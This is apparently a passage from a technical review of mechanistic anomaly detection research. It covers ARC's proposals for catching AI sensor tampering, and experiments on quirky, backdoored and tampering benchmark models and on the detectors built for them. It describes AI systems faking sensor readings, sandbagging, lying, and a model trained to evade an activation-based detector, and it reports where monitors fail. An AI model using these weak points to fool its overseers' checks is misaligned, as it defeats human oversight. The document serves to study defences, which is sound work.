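ARC often avoids having to define what is harmless by studying an easier problem, safe distillation, which *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (Hilton, 2024) describes as a variant of MAD. Safe distillation assumes a slow model that people trust and a fast model that they don't. An anomaly is any case where the fast model does something the slow one would not have done, so a strange plan is fine if the slow model would have chosen it too. The detector has to find anomalies without running the slow model.

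This clarifies the goal, but Matolcsi doesn't see how it makes the goal easier to reach. In his example, the slow model plays chess by searching every possible continuation, and the fast one is a strong neural network. The two models often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the exhaustive search. Without such a match, the detector has no obvious way to tell when the network is losing on purpose.

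### Where the causes of two readings meet

ARC's first fix for the original problem would allow the diamond to be safe for any reason, but require it to appear on camera for the normal reason. A single camera isn't enough because the robbery, the defense, the diamond and the light entering the lens all lie on one causal path to the picture, and nothing identifies the diamond as the point that matters.

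A second sensor makes it possible to identify tampering. The method traces the causes of both readings back to the first point where they meet. If nobody attempted a theft, or a defense prevented one, that point is the fact that the diamond is safe. If the readings were faked, their causes don't pass through that fact.

Xu explains to Filan why the sensors' agreement is informative. Suppose the diamond is present in half the training cases, and each sensor therefore reports it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report it in 25% of cases, but they do so in 50% because the diamond affects both. Each sensor may also malfunction occasionally, but an explanation based on the assumption that they never malfunction together might lose only about a thousandth of its accuracy on the training cases. That assumption fails completely on a new case in which someone has manipulated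 both sensors.

The method starts with every partial explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the sensors' agreement on the trusted set. It keeps only those that also explain each reading separately on the new case. Among these, it finds the one that explains the least about why both readings are good at once, and it flags the case if that one explains little.

A small model shows why the extra condition matters. Take the earlier example in which each sensor reads s + t, the diamond's safety plus the effect of tampering, with everything measured from its average on the trusted set. Now split s into n, which represents whether anyone attempts a theft, and d, the effect of a defense. If n, d and t are independent and have variances of 0.985, 0.005 and 0.010, the covariance of the two readings is

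Var(n) + Var(d) + Var(t) = Var(s) + Var(t) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

For a single case, the product of the two readings takes the place of the covariance. A new defense (d = 1) and tampering (t = 1) each make both readings 1, so the product is 1 in both cases. With ε = 0.02, the original rule can drop the terms for d and t because they add up to only 0.015. The remaining term explains none of the product in either case, so the rule flags both.

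| New case | Product of the readings | Explained under the original rule | Explained under the two-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defense, d = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tampering, t = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the two-sensor rule, an explanation of the camera's reading in the new-defense case must include the link from the defense to the diamond's safety. It must also keep the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, because that accounts for 99% of the agreement on the trusted set. Together, these links explain why both readings are good. In the tampering case, the explanation must include the effect of tampering on each sensor, but it can drop the link from tampering to the sensors' agreement, which accounts for only 1% of the agreement on the trusted set.

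Xu gives an example in which the two-sensor rule would change an AI's plan. A robber is coming, and the AI can flip five levers at a cost of $1 each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 switches on one sensor, and lever 5 switches on the other. If the AI looks for the cheapest plan with good readings, it will flip levers 4 and 5 for $2. The two-sensor rule flags that plan, so the AI has to build the wall for $3 instead.

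Xu doesn't mind if the AI flips all five levers, since the wall protects the diamond anyway. But the rule as stated would probably flag this plan too, because an explanation could attribute each reading to its own lever and leave out the wall. That explanation would include no reason for the readings to agree.

### What the two-sensor method takes for granted

The method requires an explanation in which the diamond's safety is a separate step. If the model predicts both readings directly from the absence of a robber, their common cause is "nobody tried to steal the diamond", and a new defense still causes an alarm.

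Filan raised a different problem. If a capable AI wants both sensors to report a diamond, that desire seems to explain both readings. On the trusted set, the AI wanted the diamond to be safe and it was safe, so "the AI gets what it wants" might explain a large share of the good readings. Any plausibly good explanation would then have to include it, and it would explain readings produced by tampering as well as it explains those produced by honest protection.

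Xu answers that explanations must be more detailed than this. An AI's wanting a result doesn't guarantee that a particular action will produce it, so the explanation has to trace how the action affected each sensor. He says he is somewhat confused about this, and finds the method easier to apply to a model that only predicts what will happen than to one that chooses actions.

Improving the sensors could also cause trouble. Filan imagines two people watching the camera feeds while the AI keeps them healthy and helps them concentrate. This is harmless, but it may change how often their judgments agree, and Xu doesn't know whether the method would flag it. If someone adds a sixth camera to a system with five, Xu expects the AI to ignore it until people collect a new trusted set that covers all six. People can upgrade cameras gradually this way, using the old ones to check the cases for the new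 set. If they replaced every camera at once, they might lose their ability to check anything.

ARC put the two-sensor method aside until it knows more about how explanations work. Roger and colleagues built a related, practical method, exclusion fine-tuning, that doesn't need a formal explanation. In 2023, Xu thought the most likely outcome was that MAD wouldn't work at all. But if it worked for rare events in familiar conditions, he expected it would probably work in new conditions too.

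### Breaking a plan on purpose

ARC's later proposal relies on sensor tampering being fragile. Botched tampering tends to make the sensors contradict each other, while a botched defense doesn't. The proposal is to deliberately add errors to the plan, predict the result, and check whether the predicted sensor readings contradict each other.

Matolcsi describes a version that uses the predictor from the original thought experiment. People give it a proposed plan with some actions removed, and it predicts what the cameras would show. If any partial plan leads to contradictory pictures, they reject the full plan. Suppose a robber is on the way:

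| Actions that remain | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the door and release the guard dogs | Diamond | Diamond |
| Release the guard dogs only | Empty | Empty |
| Fake the picture on both cameras | Diamond | Diamond |
| Fake the picture on camera 1 only | Diamond | Empty |

The nanobot battle should pass this test. If the AI had only half its swarm, it might lose the diamond, but the cameras would all show the same outcome. The test doesn't depend on whether nanobots are a usual way to protect diamonds.

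Matolcsi considers the idea clever and perhaps useful in some cases, but he has several objections, though he warns that he may have misunderstood the proposal. One is that the number of partial plans grows exponentially, so a plan with 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion subsets. He isn't very worried about this, because an efficient search could probably find the revealing ones. For example, removing one action at a time would take only 40 predictions. This would expose a plan if removing some single action stopped the tampering with one camera and not the other, but it would miss a plan that had a backup for every action.

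Tampering is harder to deal with when the AI delegates it, which it could do by hiring people to tamper with the cameras or building another AI to do it. If the order to hire them is removed, both cameras show an empty vault and don't contradict each other. Matolcsi understands that ARC would then remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include "the hired people will tamper with camera 1" and the same statement about camera 2, and removing only one of these would produce a contradiction.

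He never understood how this would work for an honest plan. An honest plan succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted pictures would still agree if someone removed that fact. Filan's problem also applies to this proposal. If the explanation is just that the hired people will do what the AI asked, it has no separate parts for the two cameras.

According to a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning the AIs it builds. ARC would help such an AI the way it helps human researchers, by developing better alignment techniques. This is a reasonable limit on ARC's goals, but it doesn't help the operators recognize a plan that pays people to rig the cameras.

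The fragility test can also reject an honest plan. Suppose the robber tries to steal the diamond and tamper with every camera, and the AI protects both the diamond and the cameras. If half of the AI's actions are missing, the robber may tamper with some cameras but not others. The pictures then conflict, and the test wrongly flags the AI's plan as tampering. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote. The two-sensor method seems to work better in this case, at least in principle. An explanation of each reading would have to include the protection of that sensor as well as the diamond's safety, and the diamond's safety would then explain why the readings agree.

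Matolcsi also doubts that the test has much to do with ARC's heuristic arguments. If plans were in English, people could delete half the sentences. If plans were in a code that nobody can read, people could still delete pieces at random, or add noise to the AI's activations, and see whether contradictions appear. He finds such experiments very promising. Nobody knows how to carry out ARC's version, which worries him more than any single objection.

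### Conflicting sensors and conflicting probes

Both repairs look for conflict between sensors that agree in the actual case. The two-sensor method looks for a partial explanation that gives no reason to expect the sensors to agree, and the fragility test looks for a partial plan that would make them disagree. A disagreement flag instead compares what two probes indicate about the actual case.

One advantage of sensors is that people know what each one measures, whereas possibly nobody knows what a probe tracks. Sensor conflict could also reveal tampering when every available probe tracks human opinion. But it depends on the sensors having separate weaknesses. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a ready-made glass copy with the same appearance and weight. The camera and the pressure plate both respond to the copy, so the two-sensor method may trace both readings to the same cause, "the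 object on the pedestal", and raise no alarm. If the thief takes the diamond but never puts down the copy, both sensors show that it is gone, so the fragility test finds no contradiction either. A probe that tracks whether there is a diamond on the pedestal would conflict with one that tracks human opinion, so the operators would flag the swap.

Truth probes can avoid the problem of novelty if they still work in the new situation, because the statement "the diamond is safe" is true no matter how the AI protected the diamond. But in a trusted set without robberies, a probe that tracks "nobody has touched the diamond" also gives the right answer every time. In the nanobot battle, the robber's swarm grabs the diamond before the AI recovers it. The truth probe might then give "the diamond is safe" a probability of 0.96, and the other probe might give it 0.04. Operators who relied on the other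 probe would reject an excellent plan, just as they might with MAD.

More varied trusted cases may solve this problem more easily for probes than for MAD. A single kind of foiled theft in which the thief touches the diamond would rule out the mistaken probe permanently, whatever defense the AI used next. For MAD, the same cases might make only the defense used in them normal. Even with varied cases, the truth probe might not work when nanobots are involved. It might give a low probability to a safe diamond, causing a false alarm, or a high probability to a stolen one, which could leave all the probes in agreement.

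Some existing anomaly detectors flag novelty itself. For example, Johnston and colleagues trained theirs to flag test inputs that differ substantially from the training environment.

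## Anomaly detectors tested on language models

These detectors use statistics in place of the explanations in the Alignment Research Center's proposal. Experimenters record numbers from inside a model on trusted inputs, measure how they normally vary, and flag inputs that produce unusual values. This leaves out the part of the proposal that was meant to separate changes that matter from changes that don't. The experiments therefore show how useful the statistical version is, but give only a little evidence about whether the original idea could work.

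Any such test needs a model that reaches its answers in two different ways, and experimenters who know which way it used each time.

### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made the quirky models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. Each prompt names a character and asks a question with two possible answers. The model learns to answer correctly when the character is Alice and to follow a faulty rule when the character is Bob.

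| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum right? | Accept it if the first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36 |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if it is east of Greenwich |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
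| NLI (natural language inference) | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Contradict if the second contains a word like "not" or "never" |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying text |

Bob is often right. Tokyo is both north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so Alice and Bob agree about it. Sydney is also east of Greenwich, so Bob wrongly puts it in the north.

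Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. They called the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". An addition question, for example, gets harder as the smaller of the two numbers grows.

They first tested whether a truth probe still works when the model's answers are wrong. They trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best type of probe had an AUROC of 0.79, meaning a 79% chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth on the same questions, and a probe trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the difference between 0.53 and 0.87. When the questions didn't get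 harder between training and testing, it recovered 89%.

This is encouraging for the disagreement strategy, which needs a probe that keeps tracking the truth when the model's output doesn't. The results for label-free search are less encouraging. CCS recovered 54% of the difference when it was trained on Alice's easy questions. Because it needs no labels, it can also be trained on Bob's questions and on hard ones, but when Mallen and colleagues did this, it recovered only 15%.

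Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on late layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues chose which layer to probe without using any of Bob's questions. They took each layer's AUROC on the training distribution, subtracted 0.5, and chose the earliest layer that reached 95% of the best layer's value.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a late-layer probe can fail. A model plays a game in which it should report a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the correct move are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be detecting either. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to the rival every time, a probe trained this way scored 0.006 on the rival cases at the final layer, almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored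 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. But training those probes required correct labels for cases in which the model lies, which overseers usually won't have.

### A harder version of the test

Mallen and colleagues also used the outputs of their probes to build an anomaly detector, which distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that a detector could get a perfect score on this test just by responding to the word "Alice" or "Bob", and real tampering is unlikely to come with such a label.

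Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on both groups, then divided the prompts as follows.

| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| Names | Four Alice-like names | The last 12 Alice-like and the last 12 Bob-like names |
| Way of answering | Correct | Correct for Alice-like names, faulty rule for Bob-like ones |

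The detector learns only from the trusted set, then must rank the Bob-like test prompts as more suspect than the Alice-like ones. It can't do this by flagging anything new, because every test prompt has an unfamiliar name and a harder question.

### Features and scores

A detector of this kind consists of a set of features, meaning the numbers it records, and a score for how unusual they are. The simplest features are the activations themselves, and the simplest score is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together, the distance of a new input x is

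D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose there are only two activations, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 on the trusted set. An input that differs from the average by 2 on only the first activation has a distance of 1. If it differs by 2 on only the second, its distance is 4, because that activation normally varies much less.

The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted inputs as a single cloud. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares an input only with its neighbors, which suits trusted data that form several clusters. Let d(x, o) be the distance between inputs x and o, and let r(o) be the distance from o to its own kth nearest trusted neighbor. The density around x, and then its LOF, are

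ρ(x) = k / Σ max(d(x, o), r(o))

LOF(x) = (1/k) Σ ρ(o) / ρ(x)

Both sums run over the k trusted inputs nearest to x. An LOF near 1 is normal, and a higher one means that x lies in a sparser region than its neighbors do. For example, with k = 1, a new input at a distance of 3 from a cluster has an LOF of 3 if the cluster's members are 1 apart, but an LOF of 1 if they are 3 apart.

Activations record what is going on in the network, including much that has no effect on the answer. Attribution patching comes closer to the spirit of MAD because it estimates which parts the answer depends on. Let a be the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), ā its average output, and S the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Replacing a with ā would change S by approximately

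ΔS ≈ (ā − a) · ∂S/∂a

Measuring the effect exactly would take a separate run for every head. The approximation gets the gradients for all heads from one forward and one backward pass through the network. A variant called probe shift estimates how much such replacements would reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's output from an intermediate layer.

For Llama, Johnston and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. One score counted the dictionary features that were active on a test input but never on the trusted set.

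### Near-perfect on arithmetic, unreliable elsewhere

The table shows average AUROCs across datasets. "Same" covers the questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer, and "different" covers the rest.

| Features and score | Mistral, all | Same | Different | Llama, all | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
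| Activations, LOF | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Attribution, LOF | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.730 | 0.747 | 0.718 |
| Probe shift, LOF | 0.852 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
| Autoencoder, new features | – | – | – | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.715 |

The overall figure can be higher than both of the others because it also compares prompts across the two groups of questions.

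The results differ sharply between datasets, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the average across all detectors that score one input at a time, and the result of the best one. Picking the best detector after seeing the results overstates its performance.

| Dataset | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
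| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

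At least one detector was nearly perfect on every arithmetic dataset. Outside arithmetic, Mistral's results were mixed and Llama's were mostly close to guessing.

Some of these failures are weak evidence about the detectors, because there was nothing unusual to find. Llama never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on the hard questions in NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere. Johnston and colleagues say they left such cases out, but their averages for LOF on activations match the individual results only if these cases are included. Without the three datasets, the detector's average on Llama rises from 0.76 to about 0.84, though five of the seven remaining datasets are arithmetic. SciQ has another problem, because the answer is "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

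The detectors' failures on Population and Sentiment are real for Llama, since it did learn both ways of answering them. Population has the same lopsided labels as SciQ, but that can't fully explain the failure there, since a detector on Mistral reached 0.987 on Population. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods don't reliably detect. Two datasets are enough to support the claim that this can happen, but not to estimate how often it would happen or whether more capable models are harder to monitor.

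More elaborate ways of analyzing activations didn't help. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of LOF on activations and 0.99 with those of the autoencoder count, so these detectors appear to make much the same distinctions. The correlation with attribution was only 0.60. On NLI with Mistral, LOF scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. But simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't raise the average, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

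Looking at many untrusted inputs at once did help. The best method of this kind rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the untrusted inputs vary more. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The test sets contain many Bob-like prompts that all use the same kind of rule, which gives the method an advantage it might not have in practice. It would be much less useful for catching the first instance of a new kind of tampering.

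### The same answer by another route

The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations scored 0.828 on questions like the one about Tokyo, which Bob's rule gets right, slightly better than the 0.790 it scored where the rules give different answers. A detector that responded only to wrong answers would do no better than guessing on the first group. In EleutherAI's breakdown of an earlier run, the same detector scored 1.000 on both groups of addition questions, and 0.988 and 0.991 on the two groups in Hemisphere. SciQ accounted for almost all of the gap between the two groups' average scores in that run.

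A disagreement flag can't do this, because even with perfect probes for the truth and for Bob's rule, it would give every such question the same score, resulting in an AUROC of 0.5.

### A mechanism or a name?

That advantage depends on the detector responding to how the model works out its answer, but it may be responding only to the name. Varying the names rules out the simplest version of this problem, and detection got worse or did not improve on every dataset except modular addition. But the model saw all 32 names during fine-tuning, and it has to represent which group a name belongs to before it can choose a rule, so a detector could be picking up only this internal label.

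Mistral's results on modular addition, where sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12, suggest that this can happen. Mistral barely learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, yet LOF on activations separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.999. On the sentiment task, changing the name greatly affected the model's answers, but the detectors did poorly.

What predicts success much better is how far apart the two groups of prompts lie in the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the two group averages by the total variance:

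separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

No detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did poorly where it was above 0.1. EleutherAI computed the same ratio for the model's outputs and found that the output ratio explained only about 9% of the variation in the activation ratio. So the detectors succeed when the model represents the two groups of names very differently, and this difference is only loosely related to how much its answers differ.

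The model does seem to have a mechanism for switching between Alice's and Bob's behavior. In another experiment, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that were identical except for the name, and estimated the effect of swapping the signal along each connection in the model. One connection between two late layers appeared to play a large role in the switching on several datasets. This method can't serve as a detector, because it needs prompts that people already know to be anomalous.

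EleutherAI also speculates that a model might compute both answers for every prompt and choose between them at the end. This would help explain why truth probes still work on Bob's questions. It would also make anomalies harder to detect, because the computation would look the same whichever rule the model used, except for the label for the name and the final choice.

A cleaner test would be to train a model to distinguish two groups of names for a purpose unrelated to the questions, and to answer correctly for both groups. If a detector still flagged one group, it would be responding to the difference in names.

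### A detector that doesn't read activations

Keenan and colleagues avoid some of these problems with a method based on how losses respond to small changes in the model's weights. They compared it with activation-based detectors on Gemma 2 2B, which they had trained to give a hostile reply under certain conditions.

| Condition for the hostile reply | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
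|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography suggests that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed marker, with training to hide the difference in activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The second case is the most interesting because no single word reveals the condition. The new method's success in the third is less impressive than it looks, because the extra training penalized the model only when a Mahalanobis detector could distinguish the two kinds of input, so the model wasn't trained to evade the new method.

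Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on a quirky model that checks addition. With only Alice's prompts in the trusted set, the method separated Bob's prompts perfectly. The inputs clustered first by the model's answer and then by character, so the method distinguished the characters even when the answers were the same. But Keenan and colleagues used the original two names and questions of equal difficulty, and they scored all the test inputs together. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method detects a change in mechanism or only a change in name. Nobody has yet published the method's results on the harder version of the test.

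The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, where activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds, and about 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and sending only the suspicious inputs to theirs. This would save little time in the software-engineer case if the faster detector used the Mahalanobis distance, because with an AUROC of 0.554 it would have to pass on nearly every input to avoid missing many of the anomalous ones.

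## Experiments on sensor tampering

Roger and colleagues built their benchmark to study sensor tampering, which the quirky models don't cover because they switch between two ways of answering questions and have no sensors. A network learns to predict several sensor readings, and a detector then uses the network to try to separate real positives from fake ones. One of their detectors resembles anomaly detection, and Daniels and colleagues later tried methods that train classifiers to disagree, so the benchmark allows a rough comparison of the two strategies.

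### A vault in Python

In the first of the benchmark's four datasets, each case is a short Python program. This is a fake positive in simplified form:

```python
vault = [Diamond()]

# protector
vault.insert(0, HardRock())          # as hard as a diamond
shine = lambda items: 5              # always gives a diamond's shine
to_text = lambda items: "Diamond"    # always gives the right word

# robber
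vault.pop()                          # takes the last item, the diamond

# sensors
print(shine(vault) == 5)             # True
print(hardness(vault) == 5)          # True
print("Diamond" in to_text(vault))   # True
```

The diamond is gone, but all three sensors report success. If any one of the protector's three lines were removed, one sensor would report failure while the other two reported success. If the protector had added only a piece of glass to the end of the list, the robber would have taken the glass, and the case would be a real positive.

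Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for such actions. The easy ones never lead to successful tampering, so the trusted set uses only those, while the untrusted set mixes both kinds. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, half of them with the diamond safe, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives. Every sensor reports failure in another 35%, and the sensors conflict in the remaining 15%. The dataset has eight versions, each without a random quarter of the hard actions.

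The other three datasets use the same structure with different material:

- In the stories, an AI has to earn a certain profit, and an auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and examines the transactions. A fake positive might involve a forged website and faked phone calls. GPT-4 writes the stories and also decides what the auditor would find and whether the money is really there.
- In the text-editing dataset, a passage comes with a list of conditional edits. If the last condition holds, the edits add joy, predictions and a reference to a film, and the sensors look for these three things. In a fake positive, the last condition doesn't hold, but other edits add something similar.
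- In the programming dataset, the sensors are test cases, and a fake positive is a wrong program that passes them all. For example, a function that doubles its first input passes as addition if every test adds a number to itself.

The table gives fake and real positives as shares of all training cases, including trusted ones.

| Dataset | Network | Training cases | Fake positives | Real positives |
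|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 25,000 | 8% | 32% |
| Stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 3,825 | 13% | 16% |
| Text editing | MPT, 7 billion | 5,313 | 2% | 20% |
| Programming | CodeGen, 2 billion | 113,560 | 4.5% | 36% |

Roger and colleagues picked the smallest network that could predict the readings accurately. The predictions had AUROCs above 0.9 on the vault and story datasets. On the other two datasets the AUROCs were only 0.75 to 0.84, which limits what any detector could extract from those networks.

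### Four detectors

All the detectors start from a network that predicts each sensor's reading and whether all the sensors will report success. The simplest approach is to train a new probe on the trusted set, where the readings match the truth. But this probe may find the network's existing direction for "all sensors report success". Three of the detectors are probes designed to avoid this by using different training cases or altered activations.

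| Detector | Cases with label 1 | Cases with label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | Trusted, sensors report success | Trusted, sensors report failure |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Untrusted, sensors conflict | All trusted |
| Dirtiness probing | Untrusted, all sensors report success | Trusted, sensors report success |
| Probing after concept erasure | As for the simple probe, with one direction erased | As for the simple probe, with one direction erased |

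Probing for evidence of tampering, or tamper probing, trains a probe on failed tampering attempts, which tend to make the sensors conflict. The vault data contain 3,000 such cases, and the probe learns to distinguish them from trusted ones. The hope is that it learns to recognize tampering in general, including tampering that fooled every sensor. The conflict is between sensors rather than probes, so this detector isn't a disagreement flag. It is closer to the Alignment Research Center's idea of breaking a plan on purpose, since both depend on the traces that failed tampering leaves.

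Dirtiness probing is the closest of the four to anomaly detection. The probe learns to distinguish untrusted cases with reassuring readings from trusted ones. Real and fake positives among the untrusted cases get the same label, but the probe may be more confident about the fakes if they differ more from the trusted cases. Unlike MAD as the Alignment Research Center proposed it, this method has no explanation of the normal cases and only learns what makes untrusted cases look different. Roger and colleagues tried to focus it on relevant differences by reading the activations at the point where the network predicts that all the sensors will report success.

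Probing after concept erasure removes the troublesome direction before training. Let d be the average activation of untrusted cases in which all sensors report success, minus the average for all other untrusted cases. With n = d/‖d‖, each activation z becomes

z′ = z − (z · n) n

Suppose an activation has two entries, one for the readings (3 or −3) and one for the truth (1 or −1). A real positive is (3, 1), a fake positive is (3, −1), and an honest report that the diamond is gone is (−3, −1). The trusted set contains no fakes, so a simple probe relies mostly on the larger entry and classifies fakes as safe. In the vault data, one in five reassuring untrusted cases is fake, which makes d equal to (6, 1.6). Erasing that direction leaves one number per case: 0.19 for a real positive, −0.19 for an honest negative and −1.74 for a fake positive. The probe learns from the trusted cases that higher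 numbers indicate real positives, so it correctly ranks the fakes below them.

In the same example, the method would fail if the untrusted set contained no fakes. Then d would be (6, 2), and erasing it would leave 0 for both kinds of trusted case, removing the information about the truth along with the readings. This fits the vault data, where the method beat tamper probing and dirtiness probing only when fakes were common relative to real positives.

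Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the network and, like the two-sensor method, relies on the idea that untampered readings agree because they share a cause. Roger and colleagues continue to train the individual sensor outputs on all the data, but they train the combined output, "all sensors report success", only on trusted cases and on untrusted cases in which at least one sensor reports failure. The combined output gets no training on successful tampering, so it may come to depend on the diamond alone. The method works if the network computes this output directly from whether the diamond is there, but not if it combines its predictions for the individual sensors, which already reflect tampering.

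### What worked on each dataset

To estimate how much a probe could find, Roger and colleagues also trained one on the true labels of untrusted cases, which real overseers wouldn't have.

| Dataset | Detectors that beat the simple baselines | Gap to the probe with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | All four | Disputed |
| Stories | Tamper probing, then dirtiness probing and concept erasure | Large, since that probe is almost perfect |
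| Text editing | Tamper probing and dirtiness probing | Clear |
| Programming | None | Large, although that probe also does poorly |

On the vault, Roger and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.93 for tamper probing, 0.91 for dirtiness probing and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. They write in one place that four detectors come close to the probe with true labels, but in another that none does.

The dirtiness result is encouraging for anomaly detection. Real positives in the untrusted set also contain hard actions that never appear in trusted programs, so a detector that flagged every new action equally would do badly. The fakes were unusual enough to be distinguished from real positives that merely contained new actions. Detectors also did about as well on programs with actions that Roger and colleagues had left out of training.

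Operators would still need a threshold. Roger and colleagues showed that they could set one without true labels, by fitting two bell curves to the scores of reassuring cases and treating the more suspicious group as fake. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes and actually let through 3.8% with tamper probing and 3.5% with dirtiness probing. But catching that many fakes could mean wrongly flagging many real positives. If the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, a detector that missed 3.8% of fakes would flag about 38% of real positives with an AUROC of 0.93, and about 10% with an AUROC of 0.985.

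On the stories, probes that learned only from the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they rated fake positives as safer than real ones. The trusted stories use very simple language, while the untrusted ones include AIs that really do make the money, but by methods that sound like tampering, such as hacking, identity theft or forgery. Some feature that helped predict the right label on the trusted set evidently favored the wrong one on the untrusted set. Exclusion fine-tuning also did poorly.

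The text-editing and programming datasets lack the strong traces that botched tampering should leave. A program with an innocent bug may pass some tests and fail others, so conflicting sensors are poor evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues don't know whether their detectors failed on these datasets because the detectors are weak or because the datasets are unrealistic.

Roger and colleagues found one clear weakness in tamper probing. It broke down on a variant of the stories in which they added a note to each text stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether the auditor would see evidence of tampering. The probe could fit its training labels by tracking "the overseer would find evidence of tampering", which is another form of the human simulator and is false whenever the tampering succeeds completely. Training a whole new model on the same labels worked much better,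 with AUROCs of 0.9 to 0.95 for some versions. They suspect that the original network had learned to track whether evidence would turn up because that helped it predict the readings.

Exclusion fine-tuning has a different problem, because its success on the vault may have nothing to do with shared causes. When Roger and colleagues left untrusted cases with reassuring readings out of the fine-tuning entirely, the AUROC was 0.90, about the same as for the full method. The extra training on individual sensors, which should have preserved the link to the diamond, apparently made no difference.

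It is also unclear how much the vault network understands about the programs. Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, and both the predictions and the detectors worked almost as well as before. They take this as a hint that the network mostly finds patterns that don't depend on knowing Python. It could still learn to use those patterns to tell when the diamond is gone, but that is quite different from carrying out a plan while knowing that it involves cheating.

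### Two heads that learn to disagree

ACE and DivDis, the methods that train two classifiers to give different answers on unlabeled data, don't need conflicting sensors. Daniels and colleagues tested them on the vault with CodeGen 350M and on the stories with Pythia 1B, averaging over eight random seeds. Both classifiers had to fit the trusted labels but were given no labels for the untrusted cases, not even the sensor readings.

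For ACE, Daniels and colleagues allowed only one kind of disagreement, in which the truth head outputs "no" and the sensor head outputs "yes". They set the lower bound on the disagreement rate at 0.1, which suited the data, since about 10% of untrusted cases were fake positives.

| Detector | Vault | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper probing, original result | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Tamper probing, rerun | 0.985 | 0.961 |
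| ACE | Within 0.01 of the rerun | Below the rerun, far above the baselines |
| DivDis | Between ACE and the baselines | Well below ACE, above the baselines |

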